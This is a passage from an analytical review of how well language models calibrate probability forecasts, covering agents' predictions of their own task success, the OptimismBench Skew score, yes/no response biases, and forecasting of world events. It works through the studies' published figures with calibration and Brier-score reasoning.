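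The two setups differ in ways that could explain the contrast. In Barkan's experiment, the model that did the work also made the estimates. In Kaddour's, a fresh copy of the model read a record of partial work and was told, among other things, to look for signs of confusion. The direction of the bias can depend on which copy makes the estimate and how the prompt frames the question, even within one family of models.

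### How much of the error is directional

The mean overestimate and the ECE are equal in four of the nine cells above, so in those cells every group of forecasts with a gap was too high. Elsewhere the difference shows how much of the error ran the other way. If P is the total of the gaps where forecasts were too high and N the total where they were too low, each weighted by the number of forecasts, then

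ECE = P + N and mean overestimate = P − N.

For Claude at 75 percent of the run, P + N is 21 points and P − N is −10, so P is 5.5 and N is 15.5. Some forecasts were still too high, although the average was too low. Chance accounts for part of this. If every forecast had been 10 points too low, random variation in 100 tasks would have raised the ECE to about 12 to 14, assuming five to ten bins with equal numbers of forecasts. The reported values of 19 and 21 are higher, so Claude probably had a real spread error late in the run. Its forecasts varied considerably between tasks, but its AUROC was 0.52, so they barely distinguished successes from failures.

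Kaddour and colleagues also report Brier scores for estimates made before and after the work, which let us break down the error further. Subtracting the uncertainty term from a Brier score gives its excess over the score of a constant base-rate forecast. This excess equals the squared directional bias, plus the variance of the gaps, minus resolution. The last column below shows the variance of the gaps minus resolution as a single number, because the published figures don't separate them. "Bug search" refers to a different prompt for judging the finished repair.

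| | Mean overestimate | Excess Brier score | Squared bias | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, before | 35 points | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| GPT, after | 39 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| GPT, bug search | 26 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Gemini, before | 77 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Gemini, after | 55 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Gemini, bug search | 40 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Claude, before | 37 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
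| Claude, after | 34 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Claude, bug search | 20 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Squared bias makes up more than half of the excess in eight of the nine rows, and nearly all of it for GPT. The remainder is unlikely to contain a large spread error offset by an equally large resolution, because forecasts that rank tasks so poorly can have a resolution of only about 0.01 or 0.02.

Gemini is the exception, because its remainder of 0.18 after the work indicates a large spread error in addition to the bias. A forecaster that gave 77 tasks a 100 percent chance of success and the other 23 a 0 percent chance, with no relation to the outcomes, would have a mean overestimate of 55 points, an ECE of 65 points and a Brier score of 0.65. Gemini's figures were 55, 66 and 0.65, so its estimates after the work were probably close to 0 or 100 percent. Lowering them all by the same amount would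 have corrected only part of the error.

The errors were also lopsided. Across all models and methods, 62 percent of the estimates for failed repairs put the chance of success at 70 percent or higher, but only 11 percent of the estimates for successful repairs put it below 30 percent. A spread error centred on 50 percent would have produced confident mistakes in both directions.

### The bug-finding prompt

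In one version of the review, Kaddour and colleagues told the copy to look for flaws before estimating the chance of success. For one repair, the ordinary reviewer judged a one-line addition plausible and gave it an 85 percent chance. The bug-seeking reviewer noticed that a later step would still drop the new field from the output and gave the repair 25 percent, and the repair did fail. Overall, the prompt lowered the mean overestimate by 13 to 15 points but more than doubled the cost of each review.

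A lower average can improve calibration in two ways. The prompt may lower every estimate by about the same amount, which helps whenever estimates are too high. Or it may lower the estimates for bad repairs more than those for good ones, which adds information. Kaddour and colleagues separated these by measuring the drop for successful and failed repairs. In terms of Yates's decomposition, the covariance between forecasts and outcomes is

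Cov(f, d) = ō(1 − ō) × (mean forecast for successes − mean forecast for failures),

where ō is the base rate. A uniform drop leaves the difference in brackets unchanged, so it can only reduce the directional term.

GPT's estimates fell by 11 to 12 points for both failed and successful repairs, so the prompt lowered them almost uniformly. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points for failed repairs and 8 for successful ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. These differences suggest that the prompt helped Claude and Gemini recognize bad repairs, but neither difference is statistically significant. Even for Claude, whose AUROC improved the most, about three quarters of the Brier score improvement came from reduced bias.

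A simple statistical correction reduced GPT's calibration error more than the bug-finding prompt did. *Platt scaling*, which fits a logistic curve from stated probabilities to outcomes much like the recalibration line, lowered GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the prompt. But GPT's estimates hardly distinguished successes from failures, so the best-fitting curve is almost flat and moves every estimate close to the base rate of 35 percent. The resulting forecasts are calibrated but useless for deciding which repairs to trust. An ECE of 0.01 also suggests that the researchers fitted and tested the curve on the same tasks, because the success rate in a new sample of 100 tasks would vary by about 5 points.

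The correction also doesn't show whether the original error was a directional bias, a spread error or both, since Platt scaling can remove the two together. The fitted slope and intercept would have been more informative than the ECE, but Kaddour and colleagues do not report them.

### Is it optimism about oneself?

A model's bias toward predicting success could come from its view of its own abilities, or it could apply to anyone's work. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on a small scale by having GPT and Gemini judge their own and each other's repairs, with 25 cases per combination.

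| Average estimate | GPT's repairs | Gemini's repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT as judge | 74% | 51% |
| Gemini as judge | 91% | 72% |

GPT rated its own repairs 23 points higher than Gemini's, which Kaddour and colleagues interpret as self-preference. Gemini rated GPT's repairs 19 points higher than its own, which they interpret as the opposite. But GPT's repairs really were better, with success rates of 35 and 22 percent on the full set of tasks. Both judges may simply have noticed this. If each estimate is a sum of the judge's generosity, the quality of the repairs and a bonus for one's own work, the bonus is

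(74 + 72 − 51 − 91) / 2 = 2 percentage points.

With so few cases, the true bonus could be several times larger than the measured one, or negative. The measured bonus is still very small next to overestimates of 30 to 50 points, and both judges were also far too optimistic about the other model's repairs. The self-ratings may not even reflect confidence in the judge's own work, because the prompt asked about "the proposed patch" without saying that the judge had written it.

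*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence from question answering. In one test, 11 models estimated how likely a supplied answer was to be correct for each of 1,790 questions. About half of the answers were false. The models' estimates were too high on average, even though the models had not written the answers.

These results suggest that optimism about oneself is probably not the main cause of the overestimates. They fit better with a tendency to accept plausible work, whoever produced it. But that tendency doesn't explain predictions made before any work exists, and when the models judged each other's work, they judged only finished repairs.

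Some evidence suggests that the phrasing of the question also affects these forecasts. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models rate their confidence, ability and effort from 1 to 10 after completing tasks. Predictions of success based on confidence or ability were almost always too high. Predictions based on effort, where a high rating indicates likely failure, were more accurate and sometimes too low. If models tend to give high ratings, that would contribute to this pattern, because a high rating raises predicted success on the confidence scale and lowers it on the effort scale.

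### Hard tasks and apparent optimism

A model can overestimate its success on hard tasks without being biased toward predicting success, as Moore and Healy's students did after a hard quiz. If it normally fixes three quarters of bugs and can't tell that the next 100 are unusually hard, it will predict about 75 percent success and fix perhaps 30 percent. If the 100 bugs were unusually easy and it couldn't tell, it would underestimate its success. Psychologists call this pattern in people the *hard-easy effect*. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

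Michael and colleagues found the effect in language models. In their LifeEval test, a model is given a person's sex and current age, predicts the person's age at death, and estimates the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Changing the range adjusts the difficulty without changing the kind of question. The true probabilities come from US life tables. For predictions within one year, the models gave an average probability of 34.2 percent, while the true figure was 9.6 percent. For predictions within 20 years, they gave 80.5 percent, while the true figure was 92.0 percent.

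On a log-odds scale, the line through these two pairs of averages has a slope of about 2.3, well above 1. The models were hedging, meaning that their probabilities varied too little between easy and hard questions. Someone who looked only at the hard questions would have mistaken this spread error for optimism.

The effect varied greatly between models. Michael and colleagues measured how much the overestimate grew for every point by which the best possible score fell. A value of 1 means the estimates do not change with difficulty, and 0 means they follow it fully. The average was 0.73 for ordinary chat models and 0.17 for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before answering. Claude Haiku 3 had a value of 0.996. The reasoning models had almost no directional bias on the test as a whole, with an average confidence of 53.5 percent and an average score of 54.2 percent.

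Models may judge difficulty more easily when the question states a margin of 1 or 20 years than when the difficulty is hidden in a large program. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that models could identify the hardest problems from a graduate economics exam, but that their difficulty ratings for the other problems hardly followed their success rates. Models may also have trouble judging difficulty on SWE-bench Pro. They succeeded only 22 to 35 percent of the time, so Kaddour's results can't rule out that they simply underestimated the difficulty.

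The contract game is better evidence of directional bias, because the models saw their results and still predicted success too often. But eight results are not many, and a model whose earlier experience was equivalent to 16 successes in 20 tasks should still expect a 71 percent success rate after solving four of the next eight.

### The terminal tasks

Comparing two benchmarks of different difficulty gives a more direct test. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) studied agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. They tested two small models, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, and the much larger GLM-5.2. Each model read only the task description and estimated its chance of success five times. The researchers averaged these estimates and compared them with the results of up to 32 attempts per task.

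All three models were too optimistic on both benchmarks. The predicted rates below are the success rates plus the reported overestimates.

| | Easier benchmark: predicted / actual | Overestimate | Harder benchmark: predicted / actual | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 86% / 73% | 13 points | 77% / 62% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B | 77% / 55% | 22 | 56% / 32% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% / 42% | 38 | 63% / 22% | 41 |

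From the easier benchmark to the harder one, the models' success rates fell by 10 to 24 points. Their predictions fell almost as far, so their overestimates grew by only 2 or 3 points. If the models had ignored difficulty, the overestimates would have grown by the full 10 to 24 points. In log-odds, the overestimate hardly changed between the benchmarks. It was 0.8 and 0.7 for GLM-5.2, 1.0 on both for Tmax-9B, and 1.7 and 1.8 for Qwen3.5-9B. A lean toward success would produce this kind of constant shift, and the hard-easy effect can't account for much of it.

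The Brier scores on the easier benchmark support this reading. Qwen3.5-9B's score was 0.16 higher than that of a constant base-rate forecast, and squared bias accounts for 0.14 of the difference. For Tmax-9B, both figures were about 0.05. The difference left after subtracting squared bias was close to zero for all three models, although a spread error and some resolution could be cancelling out here too.

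Models can respond to the difficulty of a whole benchmark more easily than they can judge a particular task. On a token authentication task in the harder set, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each predicted an 88 percent chance of success. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B made a reasonable forecast but was far too optimistic about its finished work. It predicted an 18 percent chance of success, solved the task once in 32 attempts, and afterwards judged 31 of the 32 attempts successful.

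Part of the overestimate may also arise because the prompt did not describe the *harness*, the software that passes commands and results between the model and the terminal. Success depends on the harness, and with a different one, GLM-5.2 completed 84 percent of the easier benchmark, close to its prediction of 86 percent. This doesn't explain the small models' overestimates, because their best results with any harness (58 percent for Tmax-9B and 43 percent for Qwen3.5-9B) were still far below their predictions.

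### Results on easy tasks

Easy tasks should distinguish between the two explanations, because only a lean toward success would still make predictions too high. In question answering, the results favour the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues found that all of their models except the small Llama 3.1 8B were underconfident on a set of science questions and on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college admission test.

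None of these agent studies reports predictions separately for easy tasks. The easier terminal benchmark includes 40 tasks classed as easy, but Suvarna and colleagues give only overall averages. The 271 programming tasks that every model solved in Barkan's experiment would not be a fair test, because the researchers selected them by outcome, and even an excellent forecaster would appear too pessimistic on tasks with a 100 percent success rate. A fair test needs difficulty ratings that don't depend on the tested model's own results, as in LifeEval.

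The nearest substitutes are tasks with fairly high success rates. GLM-5.2 was still 13 points too optimistic on tasks where it succeeded 73 percent of the time. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on simulated household tasks, where it succeeded 57 to 69 percent of the time depending on the prompt. It was overconfident there too, with reliability curves below the diagonal. But the prompt asked for confidence in the latest action, and that confidence may be high for a sensible step in a run that later fails.

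Bhattacharyya and colleagues divided their tasks, which range from coding to proverb translation, into a standard set and a hard set. On the standard set, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank as models got larger. On the hard set, confidence remained much less well calibrated than effort, even for large models. Smaller gaps on easier tasks don't rule out a bias toward predicting success, because a model that succeeds 95 percent of the time can't overestimate its success rate by more than 5 points. Studies of easy tasks should therefore report the shift in log-odds as well as in percentage points.

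### Training an agent to predict failure

Training on outcomes would not remove the bias if it came from a fixed inability to foresee failure. Hathidara (2026) tried such training in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that completed about 20 percent of a set of text-based household tasks. At every step, the model chose an action and stated its confidence that the whole attempt would succeed. Hathidara used reinforcement learning to reward the model for completing the task and for a good Brier score, and tested four variants of the confidence reward.

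Before training, the model's confidence over the first three steps averaged 48 percent, about 28 points too high. The ECE was also 28 points, so almost all of the error was overestimation. Over all steps, the overestimate was larger, at 42 points, because failed attempts last longer and contribute more steps to the average.

This large bias may not have been optimism. When Hathidara had the model always choose its most likely output, it gave exactly 50 percent on the first step of all 64 tasks tested. A model that predicts 50 percent whenever it has no information will be 30 points too high on tasks it completes 20 percent of the time, and 30 points too low on those it completes 80 percent of the time. The hard-easy explanation fits the untrained Qwen model much better than it fits Gemini, which predicted 99 percent before starting.

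After training, the ECE over all steps fell from 42 points to between 5 and 12, while the success rate stayed about the same. Average confidence fell to between 8 and 16 percent, while the success rate per step was about 5 percent. Hathidara notes that much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. Two of the four variants became underconfident on early steps, where their confidence averaged 10 and 11 percent although about 20 percent of attempts succeeded. In a comparison run that rewarded task success and correct formatting but not accurate confidence, average confidence remained at 47 percent.

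Discrimination improved less than calibration. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. To break down this gain, Hathidara compared different tasks, then successful and failed attempts at the same task. The trained model recognized earlier which tasks it would probably fail. On the household tasks, it got no better at telling which attempts at the same task would succeed. On a second set of text-based games, it got somewhat better at this, but only in the first few steps.

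## Leaning toward yes and toward good outcomes

Models that overrate their own chances may lean toward "yes" or toward good outcomes on every subject, not just their own work. Forecasts about other people and world events can show whether they do, because the model's own success plays no part in them.

### OptimismBench

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tested 16 models on 60 invented scenarios about everyday life, study, work, business, public policy and health habits. In one, a student preparing for an exam has attended most classes but still finds some topics unfamiliar. Each model gave the probability that the student passes and, in answer to a separate question, the probability that the student does not pass. Cho and Koshiyama repeated every question five to ten times and combined the two forecasts, in percent, into a score called Skew:

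Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure)).

The part in brackets is the chance of success implied by the failure forecast. Cho and Koshiyama call a model optimistic if its average Skew is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. Fourteen models were optimistic, with averages ranging from +4.2 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. GPT-5.4 averaged +10.0. Only Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7) were pessimistic, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged +6.1.

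Each model's scores are stable. They hardly changed with the sampling temperature, or when the scenario was about "you" or "a close friend" instead of a stranger. In a comparison of 17 models in six languages, scores varied almost five times as much between models as between languages.

As a control, the models answered 15 questions that gave the probability or made it easy to work out, such as the chance of admission to a program that accepts 25 percent of applicants. Every model gave the right number, and Skew was zero. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the bias appears only when a model has to estimate the probability.

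### What Skew measures

The formula is the same as

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

Swapping success and failure leaves this sum unchanged, so the score can't depend on which of the two outcomes is the good one. Suppose the true chance of success is 50 percent:

| Forecaster | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent optimist | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Consistent pessimist | 20 | 80 | 0 |
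| Answers 58 to everything | 58 | 58 | +16 |
| Answers 42 to everything | 42 | 42 | −16 |

A lean toward good outcomes cancels out of the sum, as it does with the two wordings of the vaccine question. Skew measures how much a model overstates the probability of whatever outcome the question names.

Cho and Koshiyama's own examples show the problem. In their abstract, a model gives a startup a 70 percent chance of success and a 15 percent chance of failure, which sounds optimistic but has a Skew of −15. In an appendix, GPT-5.4 gives the student a 72 percent chance of passing and a 20 percent chance of not passing. They call this response pessimistic because its Skew is −8, but a model that gave 20 percent to passing and 72 percent to not passing would get the same score.

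They present Skew as a test of consistency, not accuracy, and it does detect a real inconsistency. Someone who asks GPT-5.4 whether a venture will succeed gets a number about 10 points higher than someone who asks whether it will fail and subtracts the answer from 100. So if people mostly ask about success, they will mostly get the more optimistic of the model's two forecasts, while those who ask about failure will get the more pessimistic one.

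A preference for good outcomes could also produce a positive Skew if it affected only the questions about success, inflating those forecasts.

### The two halves of the score

Cho and Koshiyama report six models' average forecasts of success and of failure, each as a deviation from 50. The last column below averages the success forecast with the one implied by the failure forecast. This removes the lean toward whichever outcome the question names.

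| | P(success) | P(failure) | Skew | Success, lean removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57 | 56 | +13.1 | 51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 56 | +9.7 | 49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50 | 56 | +6.1 | 47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 54 | 51 | +5.0 | 51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48 | 56 | +3.8 | 46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43 | 49 | −7.7 | 47 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro count as optimistic, although they rated failure more likely than success. Their positive scores come from high forecasts of failure, whereas a preference for good outcomes would produce low ones. Cho and Koshiyama attribute GPT-5.4-mini's score to "joint inflation, not directional optimism", but still list the model as optimistic.

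All six models judged the same scenarios, so differences in the last column reflect how favourable their forecasts were. The range is only about 5 points. Sonnet is labelled pessimistic, but it is level with Haiku and slightly above Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are both labelled optimistic.

The column can't show whether the models as a group are too optimistic. That depends on how often such students pass and such ventures succeed, and the scenarios are invented, so they have no outcomes to check. All six models would lean toward good outcomes if the true average were 40 percent, and toward bad ones if it were 60 percent. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that Sonnet underestimates opportunities but judges risks nearly correctly, which assumes that the true average is 50 percent.

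### Do the other tests help?

Most of the robustness tests use Skew again, so they show that the inconsistency is stable but not that it is optimism. The control questions have known answers, but they can't reveal a preference for good outcomes because the model can read the answers in the text.

In another test, Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems tend to overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and told it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They compare this drop with the model's Skew of +10 and conclude that the warning removed only about a third of the bias. But a model that obeyed the warning would lower its forecasts of success and raise its forecasts of failure. If it changed both by the same amount, its Skew would stay the same.

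Adding a favourable sentence, such as one about the founder's experience, to a scenario raised the estimates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet by 13 to 15 points, while adding an unfavourable sentence lowered them by 7 to 10. The models may give more weight to good news, or the favourable sentences may have been stronger evidence.

A small pilot with seven models applied the same formula to other ratings. When the models rated how significant the opportunities and risks in a scenario were, every score was positive, from +16 to +42. When they rated how strongly they would recommend acting and not acting, six of the seven scores were negative, the lowest being −70. Cho and Koshiyama infer that a model can be optimistic in one task and cautious in another. But opportunities and risks can both be significant, so the two ratings need not add up to 100, and a model that rates both at 70 scores +40 without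 favouring either.

### Before and after post-training

Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven pretrained models with their post-trained chat versions. The average answer in the table is the mean forecast over both kinds of question, and it follows directly from the Skew.

| | Skew, pretrained | Skew, chat | Average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +14.6 | +9.0 | 57 → 55 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | −12.4 | −21.4 | 44 → 39 |
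| Qwen3-4B | +0.4 | −15.5 | 50 → 42 |
| Qwen3-8B | +16.1 | +2.1 | 58 → 51 |
| Qwen3-14B | +16.1 | −0.1 | 58 → 50 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −33.7 | +7.3 | 33 → 54 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −6.4 | +18.7 | 47 → 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.9 | +21.9 | 51 → 61 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −3.1 | +12.2 | 48 → 56 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −17.5 | +36.0 | 41 → 68 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +8.0 | +5.2 | 54 → 53 |

Skew fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that post-training sets the direction of a model's bias, and that this direction depends on the model family. Because the models in each pair share an architecture and pretraining, comparing them gives much better evidence about post-training than comparing finished products.

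Post-training did change the size of the probabilities the models gave to any outcome, though. Afterward, Gemma-2-2b's forecasts averaged 68 percent across questions about success and questions about failure. Nothing in the table shows that any model's forecasts became more optimistic. Post-training also didn't reliably make the forecasts more consistent, since Skew moved closer to zero in five pairs and further from it in six.

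The eleven cases are also not fully independent, because models in the same family tend to share training methods. Some pretrained models also often failed to answer in the required format. Only 11 percent of answers from the pretrained Mistral model were usable, and about 60 percent of those from the two larger Llama models.

### The same gap without good or bad outcomes

If Skew reflected a preference for good outcomes, it should disappear when neither outcome is better. Li, He and Li (2026) provide such a test in *Beyond Calibration*. They asked models whether a label such as "contradiction" applied to each of 160 items, most of them pairs of sentences, and separately whether it did not apply. Qwen3.8-27B's two stated probabilities added up to 105.4 percent on average, an excess about as large as Gemini 3 Flash's in OptimismBench.

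When the researchers read the same model's token probabilities instead, the sums fell 26.4 points short of 100, and in 196 of 480 cases "no" was more probable than "yes" for both the statement and its negation. The reasoning in Skew would imply that this model is both mildly optimistic and deeply pessimistic about whether two sentences contradict each other, depending on how its probabilities are read.

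When two forecasts that should add up to 100 percent don't, the sum doesn't show which one is wrong. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) makes this point about a similar measure for pairs of words like "likely" and "unlikely". Li, He and Li avoided the problem when they tested Jev, a commercial model that answers questions with a probability instead of text, by using items with three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. Consistent probabilities for single labels must then average 33.3 percent, but Jev's averaged 38.0. Its probabilities for a label and its negation added up to 105.4 on average, so the negations averaged 67.4, close to the required 66.7. The positive statements therefore accounted for 4.7 of the 5.4 excess points. OptimismBench could use the same method if its scenarios had three or more possible endings.

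### Leaning toward "no"

Models don't always lean toward the named outcome. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models, including GPT-4o, for *acquiescence*, the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey proposes. The models classified passages from legal documents. One version of the question neutrally offered two options, such as "valid" and "void", while another asked "Is this clause valid?" In English, the yes-or-no version produced 31 to 203 percent more answers equivalent to "void", depending on the model. The German and Polish results showed no consistent pattern.

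The models seem to be biased toward rejecting the proposed statement, which is the reverse of acquiescence. Braun concludes instead that they are biased toward the word "no", whatever it means, but the results for a third version, "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", suggest otherwise. In that version, "no" means that the clause is valid. GPT-4o answered "no" 1,476 times, but had chosen the equivalent option 2,129 times in the neutral version. All five models answered "no" less often than their neutral answers implied. They therefore rejected the statement more often in both yes/no versions, by answering "no" to one and "yes" to the other. Part of the difference from the neutral version may arise because that version always listed the same option first, which may have led the models to choose it too often.

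*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly toward "yes" and others strongly toward "no". Models also differed in OptimismBench, so it is unlikely that all language models lean the same way.

### Event questions

Early evidence suggested that models lean toward "yes" when forecasting real events. In *Wisdom of the silicon crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) collected forecasts from 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, on 31 questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament. The forecasts averaged 57 percent, but only 14 of the 31 events (45 percent) happened. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest acquiescence as the cause. With only 31 questions, however, the share of events that happen has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the 12-point gap is weak evidence, no matter how many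 models answered.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, used 568 Metaculus questions, which is enough to rule out chance. The forecasts were too high by 11.8 points for GPT-4o, 7.1 for Claude Sonnet and 14.0 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The expected calibration errors were nearly the same, at 11.5, 7.9 and 14.9 points, so almost all of the miscalibration ran in one direction. (GPT-4o's calibration error is slightly smaller than its bias, which should be impossible. The likely reason is that Spiro compared outcomes with the midpoint of each bin instead of the average forecast in it.)

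Some outcomes may have been in the models' training data, since the questions dated back to 2019. Spiro flagged 27 percent of the questions because all three models' forecasts were nearly certain and correct. If those questions contributed almost nothing to the bias, the three models' forecasts on the rest were too high by about 16, 10 and 19 points. The models' average forecast was too high in all five subjects Spiro compared, from 7 points for geopolitics to 25 for technology, although the technology figure comes from only 24 questions.

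Even so, the squared bias on the full set makes up only 3 to 11 percent of each model's Brier score. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) reports a share of 2 to 9 percent for questions about whether territory would be captured. Models overestimated the chance of capture by an average of 2.0 points without news and 3.4 points with English-language news. Capturing territory is not an obviously good outcome, so the models seem to lean toward predicting that the event in the question will happen, not toward predicting good outcomes.

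### Middling answers to questions about rare events

Forecasts can be too high on average without any preference for "yes". Suppose a model starts with calibrated probabilities but moves each one a fraction w of the way toward 50 percent. Then

mean forecast − base rate = w × (50 − base rate).

If w is one half, the forecasts are 17.5 points too high on average when 15 percent of the events happen, and 17.5 points too low when 85 percent do. This is the hard-easy effect again, with rare and common events in place of hard and easy tasks. The same habit can look like optimism or pessimism, depending on whether the question writers ask mostly about rare or common events.

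Question sets about the future often have low base rates, because people like to ask whether something notable will happen by a deadline. In Li and colleagues' study of Polymarket questions, the uncertainty term of 0.215 corresponds to a base rate of 31 percent, or 69 percent if "yes" was the more common answer. If the base rate was 31 percent, moving accurate forecasts halfway toward 50 percent would make them about 9 points too high on average. The study's reliability term allowed a bias of up to 11 points, so this shift alone could account for nearly all of even the largest possible bias.

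Lu and Zhang (2026) report a more extreme case in *The Corroboration Illusion*. They tested small models on 500 forecasting questions from the ForecastBench collection. Only 15 percent of the 500 resolved "yes".

| | Mean forecast | Mean overestimate | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, no news | 33% | 18 points | 18 points | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with news | 49% | 34 | 34 | 0.250 |
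| Hermes-3-8B, no news | 42% | 27 | 27 | 0.192 |
| Hermes-3-8B, with news | 48% | 33 | 33 | 0.226 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 35 | 35 | 0.250 |
| Always the base rate | 15% | 0 | 0 | 0.127 |

The calibration error equals the mean overestimate in every row, but this doesn't establish a pure directional bias toward "yes". Qwen with news had almost the same figures as a forecaster who always says 50 percent. Its own forecasts weren't all 50 percent, since it ranked events better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.72.

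However, middling answers can't explain the effect of news articles. Qwen's mean forecast rose from 33 to 49 percent on the same questions once it had articles about them. Useful information should have moved the mean toward 15 percent. Lu and Zhang describe this as an optimism bias that grows with the number of articles. The model seems to have treated coverage of a subject as evidence that the event would happen. A prompt that stressed base rates and included fewer articles lowered the mean to 39 percent.

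The same imbalance also improves the scores of models that tend to give low probabilities. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) found that Google's PaLM 2 gave low probabilities both to events and to their reversals. Most events in their data did not happen, so this tendency improved the model's Brier score. To correct for this, the researchers calculated separate Brier scores for events that happened and events that did not, then averaged the two.

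This weighted score is no longer proper. When only a fifth of events happen, giving the two groups equal weight makes each event that happens count four times as much as each one that does not. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20 percent then gets the best expected score by reporting 50 percent. The correction therefore penalizes uniformly low forecasts but rewards middling ones.

Collecting outcomes before the deadline can make forecasts appear to lean toward "no". A question about whether an event will happen by December can resolve "yes" in March, but usually can't resolve "no" until December. Questions that resolve early are therefore disproportionately ones where the event happened. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows in a simulation that even a perfect forecaster's probabilities look too low when scored before the deadline.

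A test that asked each question in both wordings and waited for the outcomes would separate a lean toward "yes", middling answers and a preference for good outcomes. Of the three, only the lean toward "yes" pushes the sum of the two forecasts above 100 percent. The bias from middling answers changes sign when the base rate passes 50 percent, while the bias from a preference for good outcomes keeps the same direction however common the events are. OptimismBench uses both wordings but has no outcomes, and Spiro and Lu and Zhang, who do have outcomes, use only one wording.

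### Errors that share a direction within a subject

The direction of a model's bias can also change from one subject to another. In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025) tested four models on rows of data from 31 datasets in fields such as medicine, finance and transport. For each row, the model predicted a yes-or-no label without seeing any labelled examples, and the researchers read its answer from the token probabilities.

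The models often ranked the rows well but gave probabilities that were too high or too low overall. GPT-4o mini had a median AUROC of 0.72 and a median calibration error of 24 points. In many datasets, the whole reliability curve lay above or below the diagonal. Ren and colleagues counted a curve as one-sided if it was 20 points from the diagonal on average and never crossed it by more than 10 points. They conclude that the models can tell which features go with an outcome but misjudge how common the outcome is. Earlier work on US census data had instead found flat curves, which indicate forecasts that are too extreme.

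Errors like these are directional within each dataset but can look like a spread error when an analyst combines the datasets. Suppose a model gives every patient a 40 percent chance of a disease that 10 percent have, and gives every borrower a 60 percent chance of repaying a loan that 90 percent repay. Its forecasts are 30 points too high for the patients and 30 points too low for the borrowers. If the two datasets are the same size, the combined forecasts have no directional bias, and their reliability curve is much steeper than the diagonal, which is the usual sign of hedging.

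Plotting each dataset's bias against its base rate would help explain the errors. If the model tends toward middling probabilities when it lacks information about how common an outcome is, its forecasts will be too high for rare outcomes and too low for common ones. If it has learned false information about particular subjects, the bias may not vary with the base rate. Either way, a modest sample of outcomes from a dataset is enough to estimate its base rate and shift the forecasts toward it. A correction fitted to all the datasets together would have to apply the same curve to the patients and the borrowers.

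## Hedging, extremeness and noise in forecasts of world events

If models habitually give forecasts too close to 50 percent, pushing every forecast away from 50 percent should improve their scores. Two studies from the same research group tried this a year apart and got opposite results.

### The AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, mainly on OpenAI's o3 model. Ten copies of the model search the news independently, and each gives a probability. A supervisor model then looks for disagreements, runs more searches to settle them, and replaces the average forecast only if it is highly confident in its revision. Finally, the system multiplies the log-odds of the result by √3 (about 1.73). On 498 ForecastBench questions, the system had a Brier score of 0.1076. The median forecast of a group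 of superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, scored 0.1110, and the difference could be due to chance.

In terms of probabilities, the last step replaces p with

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), where a = √3.

This adjustment changes a forecast of 60 percent to 67, 80 to 92 and 95 to 99.4, and leaves 50 percent unchanged. It is Platt scaling with the slope fixed in advance and the intercept set to zero, so it is designed to correct a spread error.

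Alur and colleagues justify this step by arguing that language models hedge. They write that a model might forecast 60 percent for an event with a true probability of 85 percent, and that RLHF is the likely cause. They did not test whether RLHF causes the hedging, and they found that changing the prompt did little to reduce it.

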